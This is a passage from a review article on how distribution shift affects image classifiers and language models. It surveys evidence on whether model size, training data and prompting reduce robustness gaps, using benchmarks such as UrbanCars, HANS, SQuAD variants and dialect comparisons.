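- UrbanCars, where the model has to tell city cars such as sedans from country cars such as pickups. The pictures are composites with two misleading cues, the background and an extra object such as a traffic light or a cow.

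For CelebA and UrbanCars, the score is *worst-group accuracy*, the model's lowest accuracy on any group, where a group is one combination of answer and cues. CelebA has four groups and UrbanCars has eight. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare the ranking of models by size with their ranking by score. A value of 1 would mean that a larger model always scores higher, and a value of 0 would mean that size and score are unrelated.

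| Factor | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

On UrbanCars, parameter count barely predicted worst-group accuracy. ImageNet accuracy was not a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. Three models that scored 83% to 85% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2%. The last is well below the 50% expected from guessing, since the task has only two possible answers.

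Larger models are often trained on different data, so Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only size varied. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. On CelebA it was worse in 16, with an average loss of 0.6 points. On UrbanCars it scored 4.2 points lower on average, although it was better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13.

That average loss comes entirely from one group of models. In the nine comparisons among Google's SigLIP and SigLIP2 models, the larger model scored about 15 points lower on average. In the other 17, it averaged 1.5 points higher. Accuracy also varies erratically with size within a series. In one set of CLIP models with the same training data, worst-group accuracy was 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%, from the smallest model to the largest. The results support the claim that larger models are not reliably better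 on UrbanCars, but they are too erratic to show that larger models are worse.

These jumps are partly due to the use of worst-group accuracy. A zero-shot model that tends to answer "country car" will do badly on some group of city cars even if it ignores the background. The wording of the captions can change this tendency. With a different set of captions, the correlation between parameter count and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19, still much lower than on ImageNet.

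Accuracy within each group shows more clearly what larger models gain. When both cues agreed with the right answer, the correlation between size and accuracy was 0.52. It was 0.49 when only the background was misleading, 0.25 when only the extra object was, and 0.16 when both were. Sarridis and colleagues infer that larger models get better at exploiting context, which helps them only when the context is right. The correlations fit this, but all are positive, so larger models did not generally do worse even when both cues were misleading.

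Training dataset size correlated with accuracy in all these groups, with coefficients of 0.50 to 0.61, including 0.54 when both cues were misleading. Part of this trend reflects the difference between very small datasets and all the others. Models trained on 13 million examples from one unfiltered collection averaged 21% on UrbanCars and only 4% on ImageNet. Between LAION's 400 million and 2 billion images, average UrbanCars accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 62.2%.

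Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The researchers attribute the whole difference to data curation, but the two averages cover different kinds of models. The same study found no difference on UrbanCars between models trained on filtered and unfiltered collections of about a billion examples. Both groups averaged 62.0%, although the models trained on filtered data scored 23 points higher on ImageNet and 28 points higher on CelebA.

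These results are the best support in image recognition for the no-shrinkage version of the brittleness prediction, at least for parameter count and for shifts that make several cues misleading at once. Better performance was clearly possible at moderate size, since a SigLIP model with far fewer parameters than the largest in the study scored 83.1% on ImageNet, 89.2% in its worst CelebA group and 86.4% in its worst UrbanCars group. The benefit of larger datasets fits the coverage version, since a bigger collection of web pictures presumably contains more pickups in city streets, but the study did not examine which pictures made the difference.

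## Language models fine-tuned on a single task

From about 2019 to 2024, developers who wanted a program to sort reviews or answer questions about a text usually fine-tuned a pretrained language model on thousands of labeled examples of that one task. Most developers now describe the task to a general-purpose model in a prompt. The studies of fine-tuned models are therefore partly of historical interest, and most of the models in them are tiny by current standards. One advantage they have over later work is that a model fine-tuned on film reviews, for example, has an obvious reference dataset, so it is fairly clear which data count as OOD.

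### Before and after pretraining

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained older and newer models on text from one source and tested them on text from another. The older models counted words or processed vectors that each stood for a single word. The newer ones were BERT and its relatives, which use the transformer design behind nearly all current language models. The table shows scores on the original source and then on the new one. For the two similarity tasks, the score is a correlation multiplied by 100.

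| Task and shift | Older network | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: long film reviews to short ones | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| Sentiment: short film reviews to long ones | 87.5 → 78.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 93.6 → 88.3 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| Sentence similarity: image captions to video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 92.8 → 90.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
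| Sentence similarity: headlines to other news text | 66.2 → −1.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| Reading: CNN articles to Daily Mail articles | 39.0 → 29.7 | 53.2 → 46.7 | 67.2 → 59.8 | 71.5 → 72.2 |

Higher ID accuracy explains only part of the improvement. One older network scored 91.3% on long film reviews, almost the same as BERT Base, but 79.9% on short ones, nearly 8 points below BERT Base. Pretraining therefore brought effective robustness, which design changes alone rarely did for image classifiers trained on the same data. Some shifts barely affected the pretrained models. In an inference task, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, BERT Base trained on telephone conversations scored 81.4% on those, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

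Larger models did not have smaller gaps. BERT Large has about three times as many parameters as BERT Base, but its gap was the same on one sentiment shift, wider on the other, and 25 points rather than 17 on headlines. The related ALBERT models showed no benefit from size either. These results support the version of the brittleness prediction in which gaps do not shrink with scale, though a threefold difference in size is a narrow basis for a claim about scale. On news articles, the gap widened by about a point from BERT Base to BERT Large even though accuracy on the new source rose by 13 points, so the gap alone can miss large improvements.

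RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was pretrained on ten times as much text, mostly had smaller gaps between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance. Hendrycks and colleagues credit more varied data. The amount of text can't be the only factor, since one set of the older word vectors was trained on 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and BERT on only about 3 billion. But RoBERTa's text was both more varied and more plentiful than BERT's, so comparing the two models does not show how much each difference contributed.

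Some of the gaps also reflect the difficulty of the test. In the reverse of the news experiment, every model trained on the Daily Mail did at least as well on CNN as on the Daily Mail, probably because the CNN questions were easier.

### New passages for an old test

SQuAD is a reading test made of Wikipedia passages and questions whose answers are phrases in the passage. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets the same way, from new Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They kept the crowd workers' instructions, pay and quality checks nearly identical, so that only the source of the passages changed. They then tested over 100 models submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard on these sets.

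The F1 score measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of an accepted one. The models' average F1 fell by 1.5 points on the new Wikipedia passages, 3.8 on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. Members of the research team practised on 500 questions and then answered about a thousand from each set. Their F1 was 0.1 points lower on the New York Times, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon. Like ImageNetV2, these test sets are therefore not much harder for people than the original.

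The models again fell close to a line, and the fit was better on the probit scale. The last column below is calculated from the two scores.

| Model | SQuAD | Amazon | Gap (points) | Probit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 | 0.59 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | 16.7 | 0.57 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 | 0.58 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 0.57 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 | 0.75 |
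| People | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 | 0.24 |

The gap between SQuAD and Amazon review scores more than halved from the older BiDAF network to XLNet-123, which contradicts the claim, as worded, that the gap does not shrink. But the drop hardly changed on a probit scale, so the later models seem to have improved at reading comprehension in general without becoming more robust at a given SQuAD score. People had the same SQuAD score as XLNet but lost less than a quarter as much on Amazon reviews. This comparison is much better evidence than a gap alone for the view that models and people read in different ways.

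The researchers could not explain the losses. They compared the test sets by answer type, by how much the wording of question and passage differed, and by the reasoning required. Reddit and Amazon questions more often needed world knowledge to connect the wording of the question with that of the passage (about 20% of a sample, against 8% for SQuAD). Each of these differences explained at most a small part of the drop. Training on more datasets helped some models. Delphi, trained on six question-answering datasets, beat every SQuAD model on Reddit and Amazon and lay well above the line, but many others with the same extra data stayed close to it.

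### Fine-tuning and prompting

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, extended this comparison to more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. SQuAD was again the reference. The 15 shifted datasets included the four sets of new passages, along with trivia questions, medical articles, film plots and school textbooks.

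Models fine-tuned in the standard way followed the same trend regardless of their design. Two training methods meant to increase robustness did not raise models above this trend, and neither did updating only a small share of the weights. Among fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, size was not strongly correlated with effective robustness.

Models prompted zero-shot or few-shot (with a few solved examples) lay well above the trend. The best fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best few-shot model, but the two did about equally well on the shifted datasets. Awadalla and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT models on 1,024 examples instead of 16 raised the models' SQuAD scores but lowered their effective robustness. Fine-tuning CLIP similarly lowered its effective robustness.

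Shi and colleagues' objection about CLIP applies here too, since the prompted models had not trained on SQuAD. Prompting also did not give higher scores on shifted data, at least when comparing the two best models. Its advantage in 2022 was giving the same OOD performance without a large training set.

Model size also complicates the comparison, because researchers mostly prompted large models and fine-tuned small ones. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, with the same number of examples. The two methods generalized about equally well to tests designed to be difficult, and results varied widely for both. The two studies are compatible if the damage comes from fine-tuning on a large dataset, since this one used only a few examples.

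### The word-overlap shortcut

"The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", although every word of the second sentence appears in the first. A model that answers "implied" whenever the words overlap like this will get the example wrong but still do well on MNLI, the standard training set for inference. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs that fit this rule and only 261 that contradict it. About half of the contradicting pairs contain a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can handle them with a second shortcut based on negation and still rely on word overlap elsewhere.

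HANS tests whether a model assumes that one sentence implies another whenever it contains all of the other's words. The test has 1,000 sentence pairs from each of 30 templates. It also covers two narrower forms of this shortcut. One accepts any unbroken stretch of the first sentence, which wrongly leads from "The doctor near the actor danced" to "The actor danced". The other accepts any complete clause, which wrongly leads from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to "The artist slept". The shortcuts give the right answer on half the pairs.

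Four models, including BERT, were nearly perfect on the half of HANS where the shortcut gives the right answer. They mostly scored below 10% on the other half, where guessing would give 50%. BERT got every pair wrong in which the only change was swapping the subject and object. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS. Crowd workers scored only 76%, but they did about equally well on both halves, so they were probably not using the shortcut.

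Later models did better. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) reports average accuracy over five training runs. It also reports tests on PAWS, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. One pair is "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

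| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, not pretrained | None | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT Base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT Large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa Base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa Large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

Model size and pretraining data both helped on HANS, unlike on the film reviews. Neither helped much on PAWS, where every model did worse than guessing.

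Tu and colleagues traced the improvement to rare counterexamples in the fine-tuning data. By their count, 727 of MNLI's 393,000 training pairs have complete word overlap even though the first sentence does not imply the second. They removed pairs without this implication from the training set, starting with those with the most overlap. Once they had removed 6.4%, most pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS, no better than a network without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect.

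The counterexamples also took longer to learn. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Longer fine-tuning thus helped here, although it reduced the effective robustness of image models. It probably helped because the fine-tuning data contained examples of what the test required. PAWS was harder to learn than HANS, and its sentences were more than twice as long on average. Models trained directly on about 12,000 PAWS examples struggled to reach 90% accuracy, while those trained on the same number of HANS examples quickly reached 100%.

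Tu and colleagues conclude that pretrained models do not extrapolate to patterns missing from their training data. This is close to Marcus's view and is good evidence for the coverage version of the prediction. But the coverage was very thin, with counterexamples making up fewer than one in 500 training pairs by the strict count. A network without pretraining had the same counterexamples and learned nothing useful from them. Something in pretraining enabled the other models to learn from a few hundred counterexamples, but the experiment does not show what.

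Scores on HANS also depend heavily on randomness in fine-tuning. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the last layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on the HANS pairs with subject and object exchanged ranged from 0% to 66%.

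Ordinary test accuracy therefore did not show which models had learned to ignore word order. As with the tumour images from a new hospital, several rules fit the training data, and small chance differences between runs determined which one a model learned. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work which found that the models that used grammar and those that used the shortcut lie in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights. The difference between them is more than noise in the scores. Because of this difference, comparing one small model with one large model on HANS reveals little about the effect of size. The problem seems less serious for ordinary question answering, where Awadalla and colleagues found no substantial difference in average robustness between repeated runs of RoBERTa.

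### Solved and unsolved tests

By 2023 some researchers thought that the usual shifts had become too easy. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced BOSS, a harder collection of 20 datasets for five tasks. Each task has one large, varied ID dataset, such as Amazon reviews for sentiment, and three OOD datasets (*Robustness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey). Five established methods for improving robustness gave no significant gain over ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models beat large language models on ID data when they had enough training examples, but large models with examples in the prompt did better on OOD data. Both still had difficulties. Because Yuan and colleagues deliberately chose challenging shifts, the remaining losses don't show whether gaps on older tests had closed.

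In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) returned to older tests, taking 101 pairings of training and test data from 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022. They fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. On 14 pairings, at least one model scored over 90% on in-distribution data and lost no more than 3 points on out-of-distribution data. A small model was usually enough to achieve this. The other pairings included nearly all those for checking claims and recognising paraphrases, where losses were larger.

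Tests designed to be difficult gave mixed results. For each test, the table shows the best score among models that scored at least 85 on in-distribution (ID) data, and how far that score fell below the same model's ID score.

| Test | Best score | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, word overlap | 98.9 | −6.8 (a gain) |
| HANS, unbroken stretch | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| HANS, complete clause | 71.2 | 21.1 |
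| PAWS | 50.9 | 42.2 |
| SQuAD passages with a distracting sentence | 84.1 | 9.7 |

The last row shows results on the test by Jia and Liang that Marcus cited in 2018, when sixteen models had averaged 36% on it. An average is not directly comparable to a best score, but a loss of less than 10 points on sentences written to mislead is a large improvement.

The HANS results fit the coverage version well. Tu and colleagues had found that 85% of MNLI's counterexamples were of the word-overlap type, which is the part of HANS that the best model has solved. Gupta and colleagues also trained an 11-billion-parameter model on WANLI, a higher-quality dataset, and found no large drop in accuracy on any part of HANS. But the model scored only 78.3% on its own in-distribution test, so it had less accuracy to lose.

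Average accuracy on simple tests of basic skills generally rose with model size and then levelled off. Every model scored over 89% on the ordinary test of deciding whether two questions are duplicates, but average accuracy was as low as 51% on 53 sets of simple examples that tested skills such as handling negation and synonyms. On several of these sets, accuracy fell by 10% from one model size to the next. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters were no better than the best older one, which had 11 billion.

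Some of the earlier evidence of brittleness was exaggerated. Automatic attacks, which alter words or letters until a model changes its answer, had seemed to succeed almost every time. Gupta and colleagues examined five attacks and found that, for three of them, about 40% of the altered inference examples no longer had the same right answer, so a model that changed its answer was not necessarily wrong. When they counted only attacks that preserved the right answer and got past a simple detector, the success rate of one attack on the largest GPT-2 model fell from 94.9% to 6%. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-4 judged the right answers, with an estimated error rate of 10 to 20%, but those errors are far too few to explain the drop.

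OOD tests can also understate a model's reliance on shortcuts. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) finds that question-answering datasets used as OOD tests differ widely in how well they reveal this reliance. Some shortcuts still work after the shift, as with the chest tubes in X-rays. An average over 15 datasets, such as the one Awadalla and colleagues used, mixes informative tests with uninformative ones. Their finding that size had little effect on robustness therefore doesn't show whether the larger models relied less on shortcuts.

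## How language-model gaps change with compute and training data

General-purpose language models are trained on a broad sample of the web and then used for tasks they weren't fine-tuned for. To study how these models change with scale, researchers train dozens or hundreds of them, from very small to moderately large, on text they have chosen, then test each one on several other kinds of text. This design separates the effects of size, computing power and data far better than comparing commercial products does. Its main weakness is that it mostly measures how well a model predicts text, which is only indirectly related to how useful the model is.

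### Why the studies measure loss

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its *loss*, measured in *nats*, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39 nats, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69 nats. Some researchers convert the loss to *bits per byte*, which allows a fair comparison between models that divide text into tokens differently.

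For a multiple-choice question, researchers usually compute the loss on the right answer. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 5%, a larger one gives it 24%, and both rank a wrong answer higher. Accuracy is zero for both, but the loss falls from 3.0 to 1.4. On many tests, small models still rank a wrong answer higher while the right answer's probability rises, so accuracy could stay flat over a wide range of model sizes and then jump suddenly.

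Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, checked how well loss predicts accuracy. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and fitted the formula

average error = ε − k · exp(−cL)

where L is the loss on a standard web corpus and ε, k and c are fitted constants. From experiments that used a twentieth of the compute, they predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 tasks to within one percentage point. Individual tasks were harder to predict, and the method applies to models trained on the same data. Loss is therefore a fair guide to average accuracy within one series of models, but a low loss doesn't guarantee success on any particular task.

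### What is unfamiliar to a web-trained model

*Out-of-distribution* is hard to define for language models. According to *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on detecting unusual inputs, this is because companies keep their training data secret, the data are so broad that it is hard to find anything outside them, and training has several phases. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) reports that a growing share of studies claim to test generalization without considering how the test data relate to the training data. The main reason, according to the review, is probably that training corpora are huge and often private.

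*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) creates a clean case of distribution shift by training a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typing errors, and then testing it on stories with typing errors. The errors are new to this model, but results from a small storytelling model may not carry over to one trained on the web.

Most studies of scale use public corpora and compare a model's loss on one kind of text with its loss on another. Some of this text is clearly unfamiliar to the model, such as program code when the training corpus contained almost no code, but some is only uncommon, such as Nigerian English for a model trained on the web. Many of the measured gaps are therefore between common and rare material, while critics' strongest claims are about material that a model has never encountered.

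### Predicting one loss from another

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six public corpora, 528 in all, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The corpora ranged from ordinary web text to StarCoder, which consists entirely of program code. The researchers then measured each model's loss on the other corpora and on multiple-choice tests. The losses followed a *shifted power law*:

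L₁ ≈ K · (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁|₀

- L₀ is the model's loss on the kind of text it was trained on, and L₁ is the same model's loss on some other text.
- E₀ is the loss on the training source that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- E₁|₀ is the loss on the other text that would remain for a model that had learned the training source perfectly.
- K and κ are constants fitted to each pair of sources. K sets the steepness of the curve and κ its bend.

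If κ is 1, each improvement on the training source brings a proportional improvement on the other text. If κ is above 1, returns diminish. With K = 1 and κ = 1.5, lowering L₀ − E₀ from 1.0 to 0.8 lowers the other loss by 0.28, but lowering it from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the other loss by only 0.16. With κ = 0.7, returns increase, and the same two steps lower the other loss by 0.14 and 0.20.

Returns diminished when models trained on text with little or no code had to predict code. Even a very good model of English gained little on StarCoder. Returns increased on many multiple-choice tests, such as the school science questions in ARC-Easy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that these questions resemble rare parts of the training data, which models learn only at large scale or late in training. If so, scale helps with rare as well as common material, provided it is in the corpus.

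The term E₁|₀ matters most for the brittleness prediction. If it is higher than the loss that direct training on the other text would reach, no amount of scale on the original corpus will close the gap. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found this even for SlimPajama and SmolLM, two fairly similar text mixtures. LeJeune and colleagues derived the same pattern for linear models, whose error on new data levelled off above zero when the training data lacked some directions of variation.

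The height of this floor is much less certain than the shape of the curve. The curves correctly predicted the losses of 3.3-billion-parameter models trained with 20 times as much compute as any model used in the fit, but those models were still above the floor. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call the floor fundamentally difficult to estimate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem by fitting ordinary scaling laws to several independent samples of 128 small training runs. The fits agreed well near the data but gave widely different floors.

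### What moves the curve

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied which training decisions change these curves. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training), some from public models and others from their own models of up to about 420 million parameters. They then compared sets of models that differed in one respect to see whether they fell on the same curve.

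Changing the number or width of the layers, the learning rate, or the length of text a model takes in at once did not move the curve. Changing the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, had a minor effect. Replacing Llama with Mamba also barely moved the curve, which is surprising because Llama, a transformer, compares each token directly with earlier ones, while Mamba condenses the earlier text into a running summary. Changing the training corpus moved the curve substantially. Similarly, training on images from a different source had moved image models off their usual line, while using a larger network rarely had.

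The table compares models of about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens of training. The general text comes from five web corpora. The five tests include MMLU, a set of exam questions in many academic subjects, and HellaSwag, where a model has to choose a plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

| Training corpus | Design | Loss on general text | Loss on five tests | MMLU | HellaSwag |
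|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 3.23 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |

Switching designs changed the average test loss by at most 0.16, while switching corpora changed it by up to 0.87. The models trained on The Pile were the best at predicting general text but did much worse on the tests than those trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. More than half of FineWeb-Edu's advantage came from MMLU. On HellaSwag, the models trained on C4 were slightly better. No corpus was best for everything, which was also true of the six image sources that Nguyen and colleagues compared.

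Loss was useful here because some models did very poorly on the tests. Mamba never scored better than random guessing on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, but its loss on the correct answers still followed the curve.

Larger models have lower loss on both general text and the test data, but in these experiments a larger model has no lower test loss than a smaller one with the same loss on general text. Lourie and colleagues found the same for two versions of the transformer that differ in where they rescale their internal signals. They also warn that the match between loss and ability no longer holds when the training data change.

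One exception is a set of public models that lay off the curve despite having the same design and training data, possibly because they used the same weights for reading tokens and for predicting them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which adding layers gradually during training changed how loss translated into accuracy. All the designs they compared learn by predicting the next token. They did not test the explicit world models that Marcus recommends, so the results don't rule out that such a design would make a difference.

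### Relative scaling laws

Held and colleagues study whether language models catch up, as training compute grows, for groups of users whose language they handle badly. They model the ratio of two losses, which they call relative error, as γ · F^Δβ, where F is training compute. The gap narrows with more compute if Δβ is negative and widens if it is positive. Even a very small exponent can matter over a large enough range of compute. For example, a Δβ of 0.0035 raises the ratio by about 0.8% for each tenfold increase in compute.

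The formula assumes that both losses keep falling toward zero, but the curves of Brandfonbrener and colleagues have floors. If both losses level off, their ratio will approach the ratio of the two floors, whatever the sign of Δβ. The exponent therefore describes the measured range of compute and may be misleading far beyond it.

Held and colleagues trained 85 models on each of three corpora: the Common Pile, which contains only openly licensed and public-domain text; DCLM Baseline, which is filtered web text; and Nemotron-CC, which adds machine-written paraphrases to web text. Training compute ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. At each level of compute, they tried models of different sizes, training the smaller ones on more text to keep the total computation equal, and used the best combination of model size and amount of text to fit the scaling laws.

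#### Academic subjects

Held and colleagues used the science, technology, engineering and mathematics subjects in MMLU as the baseline. The table shows how much worse the loss was on other subjects at the smallest and largest budgets.

| Training corpus | Humanities | Social sciences | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 29% → within 5% | 16% → within 5% | 19% → within 5% |
| DCLM Baseline | 21% → 12% | 8% → 2% | 4% → none |
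| Nemotron-CC | 21% → 4% | 9% → none | 8% → none |

Every gap shrank on all three corpora. The difference in loss between humanities and science on Nemotron-CC also fell, from 0.71 to about 0.05, so the result doesn't depend on using ratios. The largest remaining gap was for humanities on DCLM Baseline. The humanities group includes law and philosophy. Held and colleagues point out that good legal and philosophical writing is sparse in web text, while the Common Pile includes public legal documents.

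This is clear evidence against the no-shrinkage version of the brittleness prediction for loss. It is weaker evidence about knowledge, because models of this size can barely answer MMLU questions. Gadre and colleagues, some of whose models were larger, left MMLU out of their main tasks and describe performance on it as close to chance. The prompts also listed the answer options, so a model could lower its loss in every subject by learning to repeat one of them without knowing which was right. Some of the convergence may come from this.

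Held and colleagues show that loss on MMLU predicts accuracy in larger models. They fitted an S-shaped curve to their own models, and it also worked for three public families, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Falling loss on these questions therefore suggests that accuracy will improve, but they did not check whether accuracy also converges across subjects.

#### Varieties of English

The results were less encouraging for the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words from each of several countries. Held and colleagues used only the written texts, because the spoken part of the US collection was not available, and took US English as the baseline. Loss fell for every variety. For each tenfold increase in compute, the gap with US English changed as follows, depending on the training corpus:

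| Variety | Change in the gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Canadian | Narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Singaporean | Roughly flat (narrowed by 0 to 0.1) |
| Nigerian | Widened by 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Sri Lankan | Widened by 0.5 to 0.9 |

A test at one model size could easily miss these trends. When trained on the Common Pile, the smallest models had nearly the same loss on Nigerian and Singaporean English. At the largest compute budget, loss was about 2% higher on Singaporean English than on US English, and about 5% higher on Nigerian English. With DCLM Baseline, loss on Sri Lankan English was initially lower than on Canadian English but became higher at around 3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

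The gap widens relative to the loss on US English. A gap that grows from 4% to 5% of that loss still shrinks in bits per byte if the loss falls by more than a fifth. Scale also reduced the loss on Nigerian English, but by a smaller proportion.

The best predictor of these slopes was how many English speakers each country had online when linguists collected the corpus. Across ten national collections, the correlation was 0.82 to 0.84, depending on the training data. The initial gap showed no clear relation to the number of speakers. The correlation fits the coverage version of the prediction, that scale helps mainly with material that is plentiful in the training data. But ten countries are a small sample, and the number of speakers online is only a stand-in for the amount of text from each country in the training data, which nobody counted. Texts from Nigeria presumably contain more Nigerian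 names, places and institutions, so a higher loss on them need not come from the dialect.

Model size, rather than the amount of training text, seems to drive the changes. When Held and colleagues enlarged the model and kept the number of training tokens fixed, the gaps shifted much as before. When they trained a 40-million-parameter model on more tokens, all varieties of English improved together and the gaps stayed the same. This seems to conflict with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that size doesn't affect the relation between losses. If enlarging a model and training it longer moved it along exactly the same curve, both should change the gaps in the same way. The most likely explanation is that the two studies look at effects of different sizes. Differences between varieties of English amount to a few percent, and a shift that small would be hard to see on a plot comparing whole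 corpora.

### Larger models and finished assistants

The largest budget in the study of English varieties, 10²⁰ operations, is tiny by current standards. Held has since worked with the Marin Community, an open research group, on a much larger series of models called Delphi. *Meta Models* (2026) lists runs of up to 10²³ operations, a thousand times as many. One published Delphi model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens of mostly English web text, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*.

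The Delphi team forecast the mean loss on Paloma, a collection of text from many sources, for the seven largest runs. The forecasts were off by only 0.018 nats on average, so overall loss remained highly predictable at this scale. But the mean can decrease smoothly while some sources fall further behind, so these figures don't show whether the trends for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English continued.

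*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) suggests that dialect gaps are still common in released models. Yang compares reasoning problems in standard American English with versions of the same problems in African American English. Both versions have the same meaning, so local names and topics can't explain a difference, though they might in the international corpus. She tested nine base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and all nine had a higher loss on the African American English version. The gap averaged 0.56 nats, so the models gave a typical token in that version a little over half the probability they gave one in the standard version. It ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 nats, and Yang describes it as independent of model family and size.

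Part of this gap may be unavoidable, because if speakers spell a dialect in more varied ways, the next token would be harder to predict even for a perfect model. Accuracy is therefore better evidence. Putting the problems in African American English lowered the accuracy of nine instruction-trained models by about 3 percentage points, while scrambling letters or capitals in the standard version lowered it by at most 1.2. Yang also found lower accuracy in every family of larger assistants she tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A 3-point loss is small compared with many of the gaps in image recognition, but it consistently affects speakers of the dialect.

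These assistants had gone through *post-training*, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The models in the scaling studies had not, so those studies can't show whether post-training narrows such gaps. Yang tested ten of the *reward models* that score answers during this process. Most scored the two dialects differently, but they tended to score standard English higher on algorithm problems and African American English higher on planning problems. Because the scores are so inconsistent, post-training is unlikely to correct the gap reliably.

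Questions about local customs show a similar pattern. *CultureForest* (2026), a test of reasoning about cultural norms, finds that larger models score higher on average. However, the gap between the best and worst regions does not shrink, and it grows on questions of medium difficulty. The growth is less certain than the lack of improvement, because a gap between two extremes is sensitive to chance. Letting the models reason at length before answering raised average scores only slightly and widened the regional gap on easy and medium questions. The paper suggests this is because such questions depend more on recalling facts about a place than on reasoning.

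## Reworded and altered test questions

Researchers can also create a distribution shift by editing individual test questions by hand. They take a question that language models usually get right, change something that shouldn't matter to anyone with the necessary skill, and compare accuracy on the two versions. They then know exactly what changed, which is rarely true of a new corpus or a rebuilt test set. But an altered question can be harder or vaguer than the original, which makes a drop in accuracy difficult to interpret.

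### Names, numbers and small kiwis

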